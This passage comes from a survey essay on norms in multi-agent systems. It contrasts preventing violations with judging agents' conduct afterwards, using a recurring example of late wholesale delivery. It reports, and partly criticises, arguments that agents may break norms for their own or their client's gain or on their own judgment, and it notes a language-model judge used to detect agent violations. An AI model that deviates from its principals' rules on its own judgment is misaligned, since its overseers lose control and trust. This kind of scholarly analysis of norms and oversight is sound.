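# Norms as metrics for judging autonomous agents rather than constraints on their behaviour

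## Background: open systems of agents, and two ways to use a norm

A software agent is a program that chooses its own actions on behalf of someone. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that share an environment and can help or hinder one another. Since the early 1990s, researchers studying these systems have borrowed the concept of a norm from law and sociology. A norm is a statement of what an agent in a given role must, may or must not do. Some designers treat a norm as a constraint and build the system so that no agent can break it. Others leave the agents free to act and use the norm to measure how they behaved. The choice matters most when the agents come from many builders, because nobody in such a system can rewrite an agent that misbehaves.

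### A market of agents

In an online market, programs might do the buying and selling. A restaurant has an agent that watches its stock and orders whatever runs low, and a wholesaler has an agent that quotes prices and accepts orders. On Monday at noon, the restaurant's agent pays for a crate of glasses. Under the market's terms, the wholesaler's agent must deliver them within three days of payment, by noon on Thursday. By Thursday afternoon, the glasses have not arrived. The wholesaler's agent may have a bug in its calendar, or it may have calculated that serving a larger customer first would be more profitable, but the restaurant cannot tell which.

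The restaurant and the wholesaler are the principals, the people or organisations that the agents act for and that answer for what the agents do. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) compares a principal and its agent to a business owner and the accountant who prepares the firm's government filing. If the filing breaks the rules, the owner normally bears the consequences. Likewise, the wholesaler, not its software, answers for the missing crate.

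The market is also an open system. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) uses the term for systems whose components are not known beforehand, whose membership changes over time, and whose participants may be self-interested agents from different developers. *Dispatching Agents in Electronic Institutions* (Ceballos, Noriega and Cantu, 2010) describes an open system as one that makes no assumptions about the architecture or goals of its agents, who enter and leave at will. So the market's operator sees the messages that pass through its servers but cannot see or set the reasoning that produced them. Agents built on language models fit this description at least as well as the hand-programmed agents of twenty years ago. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes the knowledge inside such a model as a black box whose contents are not easy to discover.

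### What a norm contains

Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, take their definition of a norm from a dictionary: "a principle of right action binding upon the members of a group". Singh (2013), in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, says a norm describes the interactions that participants expect of one another, which excludes private behaviour that affects nobody else. A norm can therefore cover the date of delivery, but not how the wholesaler's agent arranges its database.

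An obligation states what an agent must do, a prohibition what it must not do, and a permission what it may do. In *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum (2004) propose a small formal language built on these three operators, to which a designer can attach conditions and deadlines. In their organ transplantation example, the allocator must assign a donated heart to a recipient within six hours of its extraction. The market's delivery norm has a similar structure, but its deadline runs from payment. It is also a commitment, because one named party owes the result to another. A prohibition in the same market might forbid sellers to bid in an auction, and a permission might let a buyer's agent cancel an order before paying.

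Permissions are a first hint that norms are not simply constraints. Boella and colleagues point out that a programmer can write an obligation or a prohibition as a constraint on behaviour, but this does not seem to work for a permission, which rules nothing out.

A violation is conduct that fails the norm, even if it was unintended or there was a good excuse. The late glasses are a violation whether the calendar was faulty or the wholesaler was greedy. Used this way, the norm is a standard for correct conduct, whatever the reasoning behind that conduct. Someone or something, called a monitor, has to compare the record of events with the norm and reach a verdict. A sanction is a response to the verdict. It may be negative, such as a fine or exclusion from the market, or positive, such as a better reputation.

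### Impossible, or possible and wrong

A designer can apply the delivery norm through regimentation or enforcement. Regimentation means building the system so that a forbidden action is impossible or has no effect. Enforcement means leaving the action possible, detecting violations and responding to them. Noriega and colleagues, who call enforcement "regulation", trace the distinction to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot's 1993 paper *On the Characterization of Law and Computer Systems*. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) makes the same distinction in planning terms. Hard constraints guarantee compliance but greatly reduce the agent's autonomy, while soft constraints leave the choice to the agent and attach a punishment or reward to it.

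A regimented norm is an odd sort of norm because agents cannot break it. Noriega and colleagues liken it to a physical law such as the conservation of energy. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2007) write in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* that for the agent it is "just a fact". Like other facts about what the agent can do, it leaves the agent nothing to decide. An observer also cannot learn anything about an agent's reliability from its compliance, since a reckless agent would have complied too.

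Grossi and colleagues illustrate the difference with chess, where the same rules can produce three rather different games. In an ordinary chess program, a player cannot move a rook diagonally because the software offers no such move. If the software instead allows illegal moves, but a referee notices and reacts to every one, a player can make an illegal move on purpose, to distract the opponent or send a signal, and accept the consequence. In a live contest with a human referee, some illegal moves go unnoticed, so a player who never makes one may earn the opponent's trust. That trust would have no meaning in the chess program, where illegal moves are impossible.

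### Social laws: obedience built into the agents

The best-known early version of the preventive approach puts the constraint in the agents' own programs. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) consider a building full of mobile robots programmed by many different people. They propose that a designer fix a few laws in advance, such as "keep to the right of the path", and that all the programmers make their robots obey them. Each programmer gives up some plans but can rely on how the other robots will behave. This approach falls between two alternatives. A single programmer for all the robots would have to foresee every interaction and reprogram the robots whenever one joined or left. Robots that resolved each conflict as it arose, through negotiation or an appeal to a central controller, might have to negotiate at every step.

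How much a traffic law slows robots down depends on its design. The test case is a square grid with *n* rows and *n* columns, where two robots collide if they occupy the same point. The crudest law keeps every robot moving along one fixed, snake-like circuit through the whole grid. No robots collide, and each can eventually reach any destination, but on a 100 by 100 grid a robot may need almost 10,000 moves to reach the point just behind it. A subtler law relies on robots being able to sense their immediate neighbours. It lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the original, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and prescribes a fixed course for robots that leave the streets for the blocks in between. If there are few enough robots relative to the size of the grid, a trip that would take *t* time units on an empty grid takes at most about *t* + 2*n*, so a trip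 of length *n* takes at most about three times as long. Collisions remain impossible.

These are theorems, and a guarantee of this strength is the great attraction of the approach. It holds, in the words of Shoham and Tennenholtz, "provided that all programmers abide by the law". In their general model, a social law is a set of constraints, each a pair (*a*, *φ*) that prohibits the action *a* in every state where the condition *φ* is true. A function *T*(*s*, *a*, *sl*) takes the current state *s*, the action *a* and the law in force *sl*, and returns the set of states that might come next. For a prohibited action it returns the empty set, so the model contains no description of the world after a robot has driven on the left. Meyer and Wieringa had already criticised this practice in 1993. In a passage that Boella and colleagues quote, they complained that specifications tend to rule out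 illegal behaviour, when a designer also needs to specify what should happen if it occurs.

The designer also has to find a useful law, one that leaves each agent enough freedom to reach its own goals but not enough to stop others from reaching theirs. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding such a law is NP-complete in general, so no known method does it quickly for every large system. This may matter less than it seems, because the designer has to find the law only once, before the system runs.

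Getting agents to obey a social law is the harder problem. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, concedes that the theory assumes agents will follow the designer's law, and that some laws may look irrational once each agent has its own designer. The paper therefore looks for stable laws, under which no agent can improve its guaranteed result by breaking the law while the other obeys it, but some encounters have no stable law. The wholesaler's agent is in this position whenever late delivery is profitable, because nothing in a social law stops the agent's programmer from leaving the law out.

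### Electronic institutions: obedience built into the channel

An operator that cannot control the agents may still control the medium through which they act. An electronic institution is a software platform that does this through explicit rules for who may say what to whom, and when. In AMELI, the platform Esteva and colleagues built to run such institutions, outside agents never communicate with each other directly. The platform assigns each agent a "governor", a program that handles all the agent's traffic with the institution.

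Interactions take place in "scenes", such as one round of an auction. Each scene's protocol is a graph whose nodes are the stages of the conversation and whose arrows are labelled with the kinds of message that lead from one stage to the next. When an agent sends a message, its governor forwards it to a scene manager, another of the platform's own programs. The scene manager looks for an arrow that leaves the current stage and matches the message, and checks any further conditions on that arrow. A valid message goes on to the addressees' governors, and the scene moves to its next stage. If the message is invalid, it is not delivered, and the sender's governor reports the failure. In a trial auction that Esteva and colleagues show, a buyer called BIGWire tried to submit a demand for 0 units at 18 euros. The scene manager rejected the bid, so it had no effect on the auction.

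This guarantee does not depend on the goodwill of any programmer, so in an open system it improves on social laws. But it requires a channel that nobody can bypass. As Grossi and colleagues note, the designer must also know all possible moves in every situation beforehand, so the arrangement is hard to change.

Blocking messages works much better for prohibitions than for obligations. A buyer who accepts an offer in the auction acquires an obligation to pay. The governor lists the debt and removes it when the payment message arrives, but if the buyer stays silent, there is no message to block. Ceballos and colleagues ran into a more general form of this problem. The platform could not force an agent to act at any point, or even to move from one scene to another, and whole processes could stall because a required agent had not turned up. Grossi and colleagues cite AMELI's governors as an example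 of full regimentation, which seems too strong a description where obligations are concerned, though right for the messages agents send. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues, who work with the same platform, say more carefully that prevention requires full control over the agents a norm addresses, and that without it the designer has to define violations and handle them.

### Why most systems mix the two

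A bank can program its ledger so that no account ever goes below zero, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Noriega and colleagues use this contrast to show the limits of regimentation. The balance is an entry in the bank's own software, which can block any entry that would overdraw the account. The customer writes the cheque outside that software, so the bank can only have a rule against it and respond when the customer breaks the rule.

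The same distinction applies to the market for glasses. Its operator can make it impossible to place an order without paying, because orders and payments are both records on its servers. It could also regiment some obligations by collecting a deposit from every seller and paying the seller's debts out of it. But the crate travels in a van, and the operator cannot make the van arrive by checking messages. The Ocean Observatories Initiative, the research network for which Singh developed a system of norms, has similar limits. Its members lend one another underwater vehicles, sensors and data. A researcher who has borrowed an instrument can alter its firmware despite a prohibition, or publish joint results on an outside website. The network's software can prevent neither, though the network can afterwards demand a replacement or a public retraction, or close the researcher's account. Singh therefore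 describes the agents in this system as "only partially regimented".

Even where violations can be prevented, preventing them may not be worthwhile. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service whose couriers wait at the door until the addressee has opened each parcel and confirmed that the contents are intact. Nobody would receive damaged goods, but every delivery would be slow and every addressee would have to be at home. They also see a use for leaving violations possible. If members have had the chance to behave badly, an institution can keep reputation scores for them and admit only those with good scores to a tournament.

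They sum up the mixture in a formula. Let *S* be the set of norms that an institution wants to put into effect, and Regiment(*S*) the part of it that the institution makes unbreakable. Then

Implement(*S*) = Enforce(*S* \ Regiment(*S*)),

where the backslash means "without". Whatever the designer does not regiment needs enforcement, and enforcement consists of further norms. Their example is a rule that a transplant organisation may not use racial data to allocate organs. To enforce it, the institution adds a norm that inspectors carry out random checks every two months, and another that a hospital pays a fine if the data played a part. But inspectors can neglect their duty as well, so these norms may need enforcement in turn, and the chain ends only at a level where violation is impossible or goes unpunished.

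Grossi and colleagues think one level is enough for electronic institutions, since the designer can program the referee and may assume that it does its job. They admit in a footnote that this assumption reflects the technology of the time and could fail if institutions began to hire outside agents as enforcers. In the market, even a perfectly obedient referee depends on a courier's scan or the restaurant's word to learn whether the glasses came.

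## Conceptual arguments: what it means to judge an agent by a norm

Even if the courier's records confirm that the glasses were late, it is not obvious how the delivery norm applies to the wholesaler's agent. The norm could be a limit on what the agent may choose, a penalty the agent weighs when it chooses, or a criterion anyone can use to judge what the agent did. Researchers use "norm" for all three and do not always say which they mean.

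### One late delivery, three readings

Odelstad and Boman (2018), in *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation*, treat norms as limits. Their agent ranks the situations it could bring about, rejects every action that would lead to a forbidden one, and takes the best of what is left. In symbols, let *P* be the set of permissible actions and *u*(*a*) the value that the agent places on the result of action *a*. The agent performs

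*a*\* = argmax *u*(*a*), for *a* in *P*,

which means the permissible action with the highest value. The robots in their example gather nuclear waste on a grid. Each collects as much as it can, but never by moving onto a square where another robot stands. An agent of this kind in the market would list its possible van schedules, discard those that left the restaurant without glasses at noon on Thursday, and run the most profitable of the others. It would never decide to deliver late. If the glasses were late all the same, a van must have broken down, or the agent's builder must have left the norm out.

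An agent can also treat a norm as a penalty to weigh against the gain from breaking it. According to *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018), researchers broadly agree that agents in open systems may break a norm if they would be better off accepting the penalty. Suppose serving a larger customer first earns the wholesaler an extra 100 euros, and the market fines late sellers 150 euros but catches only half of them. The expected fine is 75 euros, so the agent delivers late. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) describes "norm-aware" agents that decide in roughly this way, by considering their goals, the penalties and the likelihood of enforcement. On this view, the wholesaler has in effect bought extra time, and any mistake was the market's, for setting the expected fine too low.

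Someone who uses the norm as a criterion needs only the norm and the record of what happened. The restaurant paid, the deadline passed and the glasses had not arrived, so the wholesaler's agent violated the norm. Neither the 100 euros nor the chance of a fine affects the verdict. The restaurant, the market's operator, a competitor and the wholesaler's own agent can all reach it.

One norm can serve in all these ways at once. A cautious builder may program the deadline into an agent as a limit and a less cautious one may enter it as a cost, while the market judges both agents by the same criterion. The limit and the cost are part of how each agent decides, whereas the criterion defines what counts as acting correctly, whoever built the agent.

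### Public norms and private policies

For more than a decade, Munindar Singh has defended norms as criteria for judging agents. In the 2013 article on sociotechnical systems, Singh reasons that because the participants are independent, nobody can prescribe a decision-making strategy for all of them, so the designers prescribe rules for their interactions. Each agent then decides what to do by its own private policies. It is bound to serve its principal's preferences but is free in relation to everyone else. Whether it complies depends "solely on how it interacts with others". Singh's 2025 lecture slides, *Norms and Organizations*, describe norms as standards "with which to judge self and others" and add that a norm must be violable.

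Judging by such a standard takes little information. A commitment has a condition (the restaurant pays) and a promised result (the glasses arrive in time). If both have happened when the commitment ends, the seller has satisfied it. If the restaurant paid but the glasses did not come, the seller has violated it. If neither happened, there is nothing to judge. Singh accepts any course of events that satisfies the norms, so one wholesaler can supply the glasses from a full warehouse and another can buy them from a third party on the day.

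In ordinary software, a run that breaks the specification is a failure. Singh wants a looser notion, coherence, for systems whose members can misbehave. A system is coherent if it can get back to a "good" state after a violation. One way to arrange this is to have a second commitment take effect when the first is violated. In an example from Singh's slides, a seller promises to ship goods within four days once the buyer has accepted and paid. If the seller does not, the seller must refund the payment within nine days. The record still shows the violation after the refund.

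Much depends on what counts as "good", a word Singh leaves in quotation marks. A refund, for example, still leaves Friday's guests without glasses. The members of a system have to agree beforehand on which actions repair which violations, and some violations may be impossible to repair.

### Why paying the fine does not settle the matter

Chopra and Singh (2018) argue in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* that a sanction comes after someone has called an agent to account, and is not part of what being accountable means. In their example, a nurse, Don, must not give a patient a controlled drug without a physician's prescription, and may lose his bonus if he does. If the lost bonus were the whole meaning of the prohibition, the rule would be "do not do this, or else pay". Don would keep that rule by paying, and would owe nobody an explanation. Now suppose that the patient's heart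 has stopped and Don knows that nobody will punish him for giving the drug. His expected penalty is zero, yet he remains accountable for giving it, and may even be praised if he saves the patient.

People praise or blame Don because they have compared what he did with the prohibition. An economist could count praise, blame and the trouble of explaining as payoffs and add them to Don's calculation, which might then predict his conduct very well. But the calculation would take people's judgement of Don for granted, so it cannot replace that judgement. Chopra and Singh's argument does not deny that payoffs help to predict what an agent will do.

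The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar case in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His targets included John Austin, who held that legal rules are threats backed by sanctions, and Oliver Wendell Holmes, whose "bad man" cares about the law only to avoid punishment. *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (Shapiro, 2006) explains that Hart accepted that bad men exist but objected that a theory built around them leaves out everyone who obeys because the rule requires it. Such people take what Hart called the internal point of view. They treat a pattern of conduct as a guide for themselves and as a legitimate standard for criticising others.

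This is also how Hart distinguished a rule from a habit. Shapiro notes that people who often say "um" do not reproach themselves for saying it too seldom. Accepting a rule requires neither moral approval nor a feeling of compulsion. Some judges, for example, may apply the law simply to collect their pay.

The wholesaler's agent with its 75-euro expected fine is a bad man in Holmes's sense. Hart's theory allows for many such people, but a legal system exists only if at least the officials accept the rules. Similarly, the market can function with sellers that care only about money, provided that whoever runs the monitor and hears complaints judges sellers' conduct by the norm. For Hart, a person who accepts a rule uses it both to guide conduct and to criticise it, whereas Singh makes the norm a public standard of criticism and lets each participant decide whether to be guided by it as well.

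### How good are the reasons for judging conduct?

One reason to judge an agent by its conduct is that an operator may have little other evidence. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* points out that others can discern an agent's internal norms only through its behaviour. This mattered less in older experiments, because researchers built the agents and knew how a norm spread from one to another. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that language models differ because researchers may not know what mechanisms are at work in them. Bădică and colleagues locate the norms of such agents in their written instructions and their training. The operator of an open market normally controls neither the instructions nor the training.

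Checking conduct does not require such knowledge. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), a second language model judges the agent. It receives a list of norms and the agent's recent actions, but not the agent's reasoning. It is instructed to consider only the norms and actions, and returns 1 for a clear violation or 0 for none.

This argument is weaker where its premise fails. A company that runs all its agents on its own servers can read and change their instructions, so it has less reason to wait for misconduct. An operator who cannot see an agent's reasoning may not see its conduct clearly either, as in the case of the missing crate.

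A second reason is that nobody can foresee every case. Singh's slides describe an insurer that wants to approve any replacement part priced above 500 dollars before a mechanic orders it. Software could block the order until the approval arrives, but a mechanic who needs the part urgently would then have to wait. If the requirement is a norm, the mechanic can order the part and explain afterwards.

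But the people who write norms have limited foresight too. Chopra and Singh imagine a carmaker that listens to passengers' conversations to target advertisements. This conflicts with the passengers' privacy, but no norm in the example forbids it, so a monitor would find no violation. They also discuss a lender whose algorithm rejects worthy black applicants without using race as a criterion or breaking any lending rule. In their account, the regulator clears the lender and can then propose better norms. Norms therefore do less damage than constraints when a rule forbids something that turns out to be right, because the agent can still act. They are no better when the rules fail to forbid something wrong, since the act is then neither prevented nor counted as a violation.

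Norms can also outlast the technology that implements them. Singh was designing for a research network with funding planned over thirty years, and expected nearly all its original technology to become obsolete in that time. A definition of correct behaviour that depended on that technology would have become obsolete with it, whereas the delivery norm applies to any seller's agent, old or new.

However, it is mainly the wording of the norms that lasts. The monitor is also technology and will need replacing. The wording may change too, because people revise their norms, which Chopra and Singh treat as a normal part of running a system. The benefit, then, is that members can change the norms and the software separately, which is useful but doesn't make either permanent.

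### When breaking the norm is the right thing to do

If an agent can violate a norm, it may sometimes have good reason to do so. In *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, Singh and Singh (2023) ask what makes such a deviation legitimate. In their view, the size of the sanction cannot determine this, because the sanction should depend on whether the deviation was legitimate. They list five possible reasons for deviating: the agent's own interests, a client's interests, personal values, the public interest, and protest against the norm itself.

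To test these reasons, Singh and Singh borrow from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that anyone who says something in public makes several kinds of claim that others may challenge. They extend the idea from speech to action, as when a self-driving car crosses to the wrong side of the road and explains that it did so to avoid a collision.

- The objective claim concerns the facts. Is there evidence that a collision was about to happen?
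- The subjective claim concerns beliefs and intentions. Did the car's software "believe" that there would be a collision, even if it was mistaken?
- The practical claim concerns the setting. Was it wise, in heavy traffic, to risk several head-on collisions in order to avoid a minor one?

A fully defensible deviation passes all these tests. Singh and Singh take their evidence from court cases, where lawyers contest the claims over days or weeks and the stakes are real. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (Supreme Court of Vermont, 1910), a man caught in a storm with his family tied his boat to a stranger's dock. The owner's employee untied it, the storm destroyed the boat, and the family suffered injuries. Entering someone's property without permission is normally trespass, but the court held that necessity justified the entry. Singh and Singh classify the case under objective validity because the storm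 was an established fact.

They also describe a case in which the same deviation is right or wrong depending on the reason for it. A volunteer helps poor borrowers fill in loan applications and must report their incomes truthfully, but overstates one client's income. If the volunteer wants to help the client buy an expensive house, the belief may be sincere, but a large monthly payment may not be in the client's interest. If the volunteer wants to offset the bank's bias against minorities, the overstatement may be valid in all three respects.

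This can be reconciled with the claim that a verdict should not depend on the agent's reasoning if the judgement has two steps. The first step decides whether there was a violation. The volunteer entered a false figure in both versions, so both are violations. The second step considers the reasons and decides whether to excuse the violation. This step is harder in an open market. If the wholesaler blames a flood, the operator can check the weather reports. But to find out whether the wholesaler's agent knew of the flood when it cancelled the van, the operator needs a record of the messages the agent had received, or must take the agent's word.

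Self-interested agents raise a further problem. Singh and Singh offer a general argument for deviating on a client's behalf: an agent ought to protect its client's interest, deviating from the norm is one way to do so, and therefore the agent should deviate. If the wholesaler counts as the client, this argument would justify delivering late to earn an extra 100 euros. They rely on follow-up questions about the three kinds of validity to catch such cases. They suggest that people, or a system trained on past decisions, could answer these questions, but all the difficulty lies in answering them. They also mention Tesla's "assertive" driving mode, in which a car may roll through a stop where the law generally requires a full halt, as a sign that companies may design agents to skirt the law.

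The evidence from the courts is also uneven. Singh and Singh found no suitable cases for several combinations of reason and claim, and they acknowledge that their sources take a Western democratic perspective. Some of their examples fit loosely, such as the ban on smoking in aircraft, which they list under the public interest. Governments made that rule, and it is not an obvious case of breaking one. Singh and Singh do not test their framework as a procedure for reaching decisions, so it is best seen as a set of questions to put to an agent that has deviated from a norm.

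### Norms inside the agent's reasoning

Kibble (2007), in *Norms and accountability in multi-agent societies*, places norms in the agent's practical reasoning, its reasoning about what to do. Take an inference from the philosopher Robert Brandom: "I am a bank employee going to work, so I shall wear a necktie." It is a good inference on most days and a bad one on dress-down Friday. Kibble concludes that the norm behind it cannot be a fixed premise such as "bank employees wear neckties". It is the whole class of acceptable inferences, including those for unusual circumstances. Most ethical systems that forbid killing, for example, permit it in self-defence, so their norm leads to "do not kill" in some situations and "you may kill" in others. In Kibble's formal sketch, an agent can draw a certain set of inferences, and the norms it adheres to are a subset of them:

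norms ⊆ inferences.

Kibble's account and Singh and Singh's can give different counts of violations. Suppose a flood closes the road and everyone agrees that this excuses the wholesaler. Kibble would say that the wholesaler complied, because the norm already contains the exception, while Singh and Singh would say that it violated the norm for a good reason. The law does not clearly favour either description. The Vermont court in Ploof's case held that the entry was justified and was not trespass, which fits Kibble's account at least as well. A market has some reason to keep most exceptions out of the norm, because a short norm is easier to check and a party that wants an excuse has to come forward and ask for one.

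Kibble is closer to Singh on what happens after an action. An agent's goals can explain what it did, but only norms can justify it. A bank robber who says he robs banks because "that's where the money is" has explained himself. If he says the banks destroyed his livelihood by foreclosing on the family farm, he has started to offer a justification. Kibble would also let agents give their reasons before anyone sanctions them, because observers may not be able to tell deliberate misconduct from a misunderstanding or from loyalty to different norms. So although Kibble's norms are patterns of reasoning, other agents deal with them largely by exchanging reasons in public.

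### Compliance without guidance

Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, objects to evaluating agents mainly by their behaviour, and argues that a trustworthy agent must act intentionally and must understand and take account of the norms that apply to it. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) similarly requires a norm-capable agent to identify the relevant norms, detect violations and make an informed decision about whether to comply. On both views, an agent that takes no account of a standard is not guided by it, even if it has a good record of meeting it.

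A small change to the market shows what is right in this objection. A seller's agent might have a program that contains nothing about deadlines and still satisfy the three-day norm, because its warehouse is near its customers and every order arrives within a day. If the warehouse moves abroad and deliveries start to take five days, an agent that took account of the deadline could stop accepting orders or warn its buyers, but this one carries on as before. Its perfect record was a correct judgement of its past deliveries but a poor basis for predicting later ones.

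Sifakis's objection is therefore a reason not to rely too heavily on a record, but it does not invalidate the verdicts in it. Singh also does not recommend that agents ignore norms. The agent design in the 2013 article includes a filter that checks each intended action against the agent's authorisations and, by default, its prohibitions. But other participants cannot assume that every agent has such a filter, and Singh advises them to "trust but verify".

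### Harms that are too grave to judge afterwards

A judgement after the event can lead to repair, deter future violations or remove the offender, but it cannot help a pedestrian whom a car has already killed. Coherence does not help either, because there is no good state to return to. Sifakis therefore classes safety as an "invariant" goal, a condition that a self-driving car must maintain at every moment.

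A record of conduct is also less useful when failures must be very rare. Sifakis puts the failure rate that safety-critical systems must achieve at around 10⁻⁸ per hour, or roughly one failure in 11,000 years of continuous operation. A few months of deliveries can show whether a seller is punctual, but no single car could run long enough to show that it meets such a standard.

Some defenders of norms accept prevention in these cases. Chopra and Singh's hypothetical rules for driverless cars require the manufacturer to install a device that safely disables a car after more than an hour of driving without a roadworthiness certificate. The device stops careless owners, but an owner can override it by declaring an emergency, for example to take an injured passenger to hospital. A regulator could still examine the declaration afterwards. The certificate requirement also allows judgement before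 any accident, because driving without a certificate is itself a violation.

The argument from grave harm shows that judging conduct cannot be the only safeguard, but not that prevention is always available. If nobody has the kind of access to an agent that the manufacturer has to the car, the remaining option may be to keep the agent away from situations where it could do such harm.

### Verdicts and scores

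A norm can serve as a metric in two senses. People can use it to give a yes-or-no verdict on a single act, as the judge in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* does by returning 1 or 0. They can also combine many verdicts into a compliance measure, such as the share of its commitments that a seller has met. A wholesaler that delivered 190 of its 200 paid orders on time would score 95 per cent.

The norm determines the verdict on each order but not the seller's score. Somebody still has to choose the period, decide how to treat excused violations, and say whether a crate for a wedding counts for more than a box of spare tumblers. Unpaid orders presumably stay out of the total, since they leave nothing to judge. A crate that arrives ten minutes late and one that never arrives both violate the norm, so to tell them apart the market needs a further scale, such as hours of delay, which the norm does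 not supply. Two markets could therefore agree on every verdict and still rank the same sellers differently. A seller who knows the formula may also try to raise the score without improving the service.

Scores can also trigger further norms. One specification in Singh's slides, about health data from wearable devices, counts violations of a ban on forwarding the data. If there are more than two within a year of signing up, a commitment to impose a sanction within ten days takes effect. Although a count triggers this commitment, whether the responsible party meets it is again a yes-or-no question.

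Another number measures how common a behaviour is. Researchers who study how norms arise usually say that a norm has emerged when a fixed share of the population behaves in a certain way. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity*, the thresholds range from 35 to 100 per cent. Chopra and Singh call what agents normally do a descriptive norm, and what they ought to do a prescriptive norm. If nine sellers in ten deliver late, lateness is the descriptive norm in that market, but all nine still violate the prescriptive norm of delivering on time. Hart's theory allows for the same thing in law. As Shapiro notes, jaywalking can be illegal in a place where everyone does it.

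## Formal models: working out from a record of events whether a norm was met

A person can tell whether one crate is late by checking the order and the calendar, but a market that handles thousands of orders a day needs software to do it. The software needs an exact definition of the norm, a record of events, and a procedure for checking the record against the definition. Researchers began to build such procedures in the late 1990s, after a disagreement about what messages between programs mean.

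### Messages that outsiders can check

Agents from different builders need a common language. In Arcol, a language that France Télécom developed in the early 1990s, the meaning of a message depended on the sender's state of mind. An agent could inform another that a crate had left the warehouse only if it believed this itself and had established that the other agent did not. Arcol's designers had in mind a program that helps a single user, where it is reasonable to assume honesty and goodwill, but that assumption is not reasonable in trade. The rule also prevented two agents from closing a negotiation by repeating the agreed price, because each would know that the other already believed it.

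*Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols* (Venkatraman and Singh, 1999) builds on a more basic objection, which Singh had published a year earlier, that nobody outside an agent can find out what it believes or intends. Suppose the wholesaler's agent announces that a crate has left when it is still in the warehouse. Under Arcol's rule, the restaurant would have to show that the agent did not believe its own message. Most programs contain no data structure labelled "beliefs", and two programs with identical entries in such a structure can still behave differently. The verdict would depend on how the builder had documented the program, so a builder could make any agent compliant by writing that it was. When an exchange went wrong, the parties could not use this standard to establish whose agent had failed.

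Singh instead proposed defining the meaning of messages by convention. A bidder who wins a lot at an auction owes the price, even if they never meant to pay. Similarly, the wholesaler's quote commits the wholesaler to supply the glasses at that price, whatever went on inside its agent. Because the meaning is public, anyone who sees the messages can check whether the wholesaler kept its commitment.

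A market can still require sincerity, but it has to define sincerity in terms of conduct. For example, it might require a seller to quote the same price to every buyer within a given hour. The drawback is that bad faith goes unnoticed until it affects what the agent does. A seller whose agent already plans to deliver late has violated nothing until the deadline passes.

### A test that uses only messages

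Venkatraman and Singh turn the idea into a procedure, which they illustrate with a fish market. The auctioneer announces a price for a bucket of fish, and the bidders answer yes or no. If exactly one accepts, that bidder gets the fish. The auctioneer lowers the price if nobody accepts and raises it if several do.

Most of these messages create commitments. An auctioneer who announces a price of 40 commits to sell at 40 if exactly one bidder accepts. A bidder who accepts commits to pay 40 for the fish. A refusal creates no commitment. The commitments do not require good business sense, so an auctioneer who raises the price after everyone has refused is foolish but violates none of them.

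To judge a run of the auction, an observer has to know which messages came first. Agents on different machines may receive messages in different orders, so each agent keeps a list of counters, one for every participant. It adds one to its own counter whenever it sends or receives a message, and attaches the list to everything it sends. When a message arrives, the recipient also raises each of its counters to the sender's value if that is higher. One message came before another if none of its counters is higher and at least one is lower. In the sample run, the first bidder's refusal has the counters [1, 2, 0] and the second bidder's has [2, 0, 2]. Each refusal has a higher counter than the other in at least one position, so the observer can't tell from the counters which came first. The first bidder's later acceptance, at [5, 4, 2], came after both.

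Any participant can then check the messages it has sent and received for commitments that somebody failed to keep. Not every unfulfilled commitment is a failure. The auctioneer can release a bidder from paying if the fish are spoiled, and a debtor can delegate a commitment to somebody else. If the wholesaler passes the restaurant's order to a second wholesaler, it has to tell the restaurant as well, so that the restaurant knows who now owes it the glasses. Venkatraman and Singh prove that, with rules like this one, a creditor always sees both the message that creates a commitment and the message that ends it.

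Even so, a creditor may not see enough to reach a verdict. Suppose a bidder accepts the price of 40 and the auctioneer keeps the fish. The auctioneer has broken a commitment if nobody else accepted, but owes nothing if a second bidder did, and the first bidder may be unable to tell which happened. The bidders can settle the matter by pooling their records. They do not need to in a traditional fish market, because everyone hears every shout. In an online auction with private bids, the operator may be the only party able to judge the auctioneer.

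The test also cannot prove that an agent follows the protocol, a limit it shares with any judgement of conduct. One bad run proves that the agent does not follow it, but an agent that passes may act differently next time. Engineers who have a program's design can sometimes check every possible run in advance, but vendors in an open market may treat their agents' designs as trade secrets, which leaves only past runs to judge.

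### The stages of a commitment

Venkatraman and Singh describe a commitment by its debtor, its creditor, its context and the thing promised. The context is usually the system in which the two parties meet, such as the market, which can hear complaints. Later work splits the promise into a condition and a result. Leaving out the context, the wholesaler's commitment is

C(wholesaler, restaurant, *the restaurant pays*, *the glasses arrive within three days of payment*).

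Chopra and Singh (2016), in *Custard*, present a language for writing norms of this kind and working out what has become of them. A commitment in Custard can pass through these stages:

- It is *created* when an event such as the wholesaler's quote brings it into being.
- It is *detached* when the restaurant meets the condition by paying. The wholesaler now owes the glasses.
- It is *discharged* when the glasses arrive in time.
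- It is *violated* when the restaurant has paid and the glasses can no longer arrive in time.
- It is *expired* when the restaurant can no longer meet the condition, so the wholesaler will never owe anything.

Violation and expiry both depend on something that did not happen. Custard expresses this with the operator "except", which selects cases where one event occurred and another did not. If *q* is the quote, *p* the payment and *d* a delivery on time, then

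expired = *q* except *p*

violated = (*q* and *p*) except *d*.

These definitions need deadlines. If the wholesaler had promised to deliver "eventually", the restaurant could never show a violation, because the glasses might still come. The bidders in the fish market promise to pay eventually, so an observer can fault them only once the run is over. Chopra and Singh (2015) gave designers rules for writing "finitely violable" commitments in *Cupid*, an earlier language that covered only commitments. A breach of such a commitment can be detected after a finite time.

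### Prohibitions, powers and other norms

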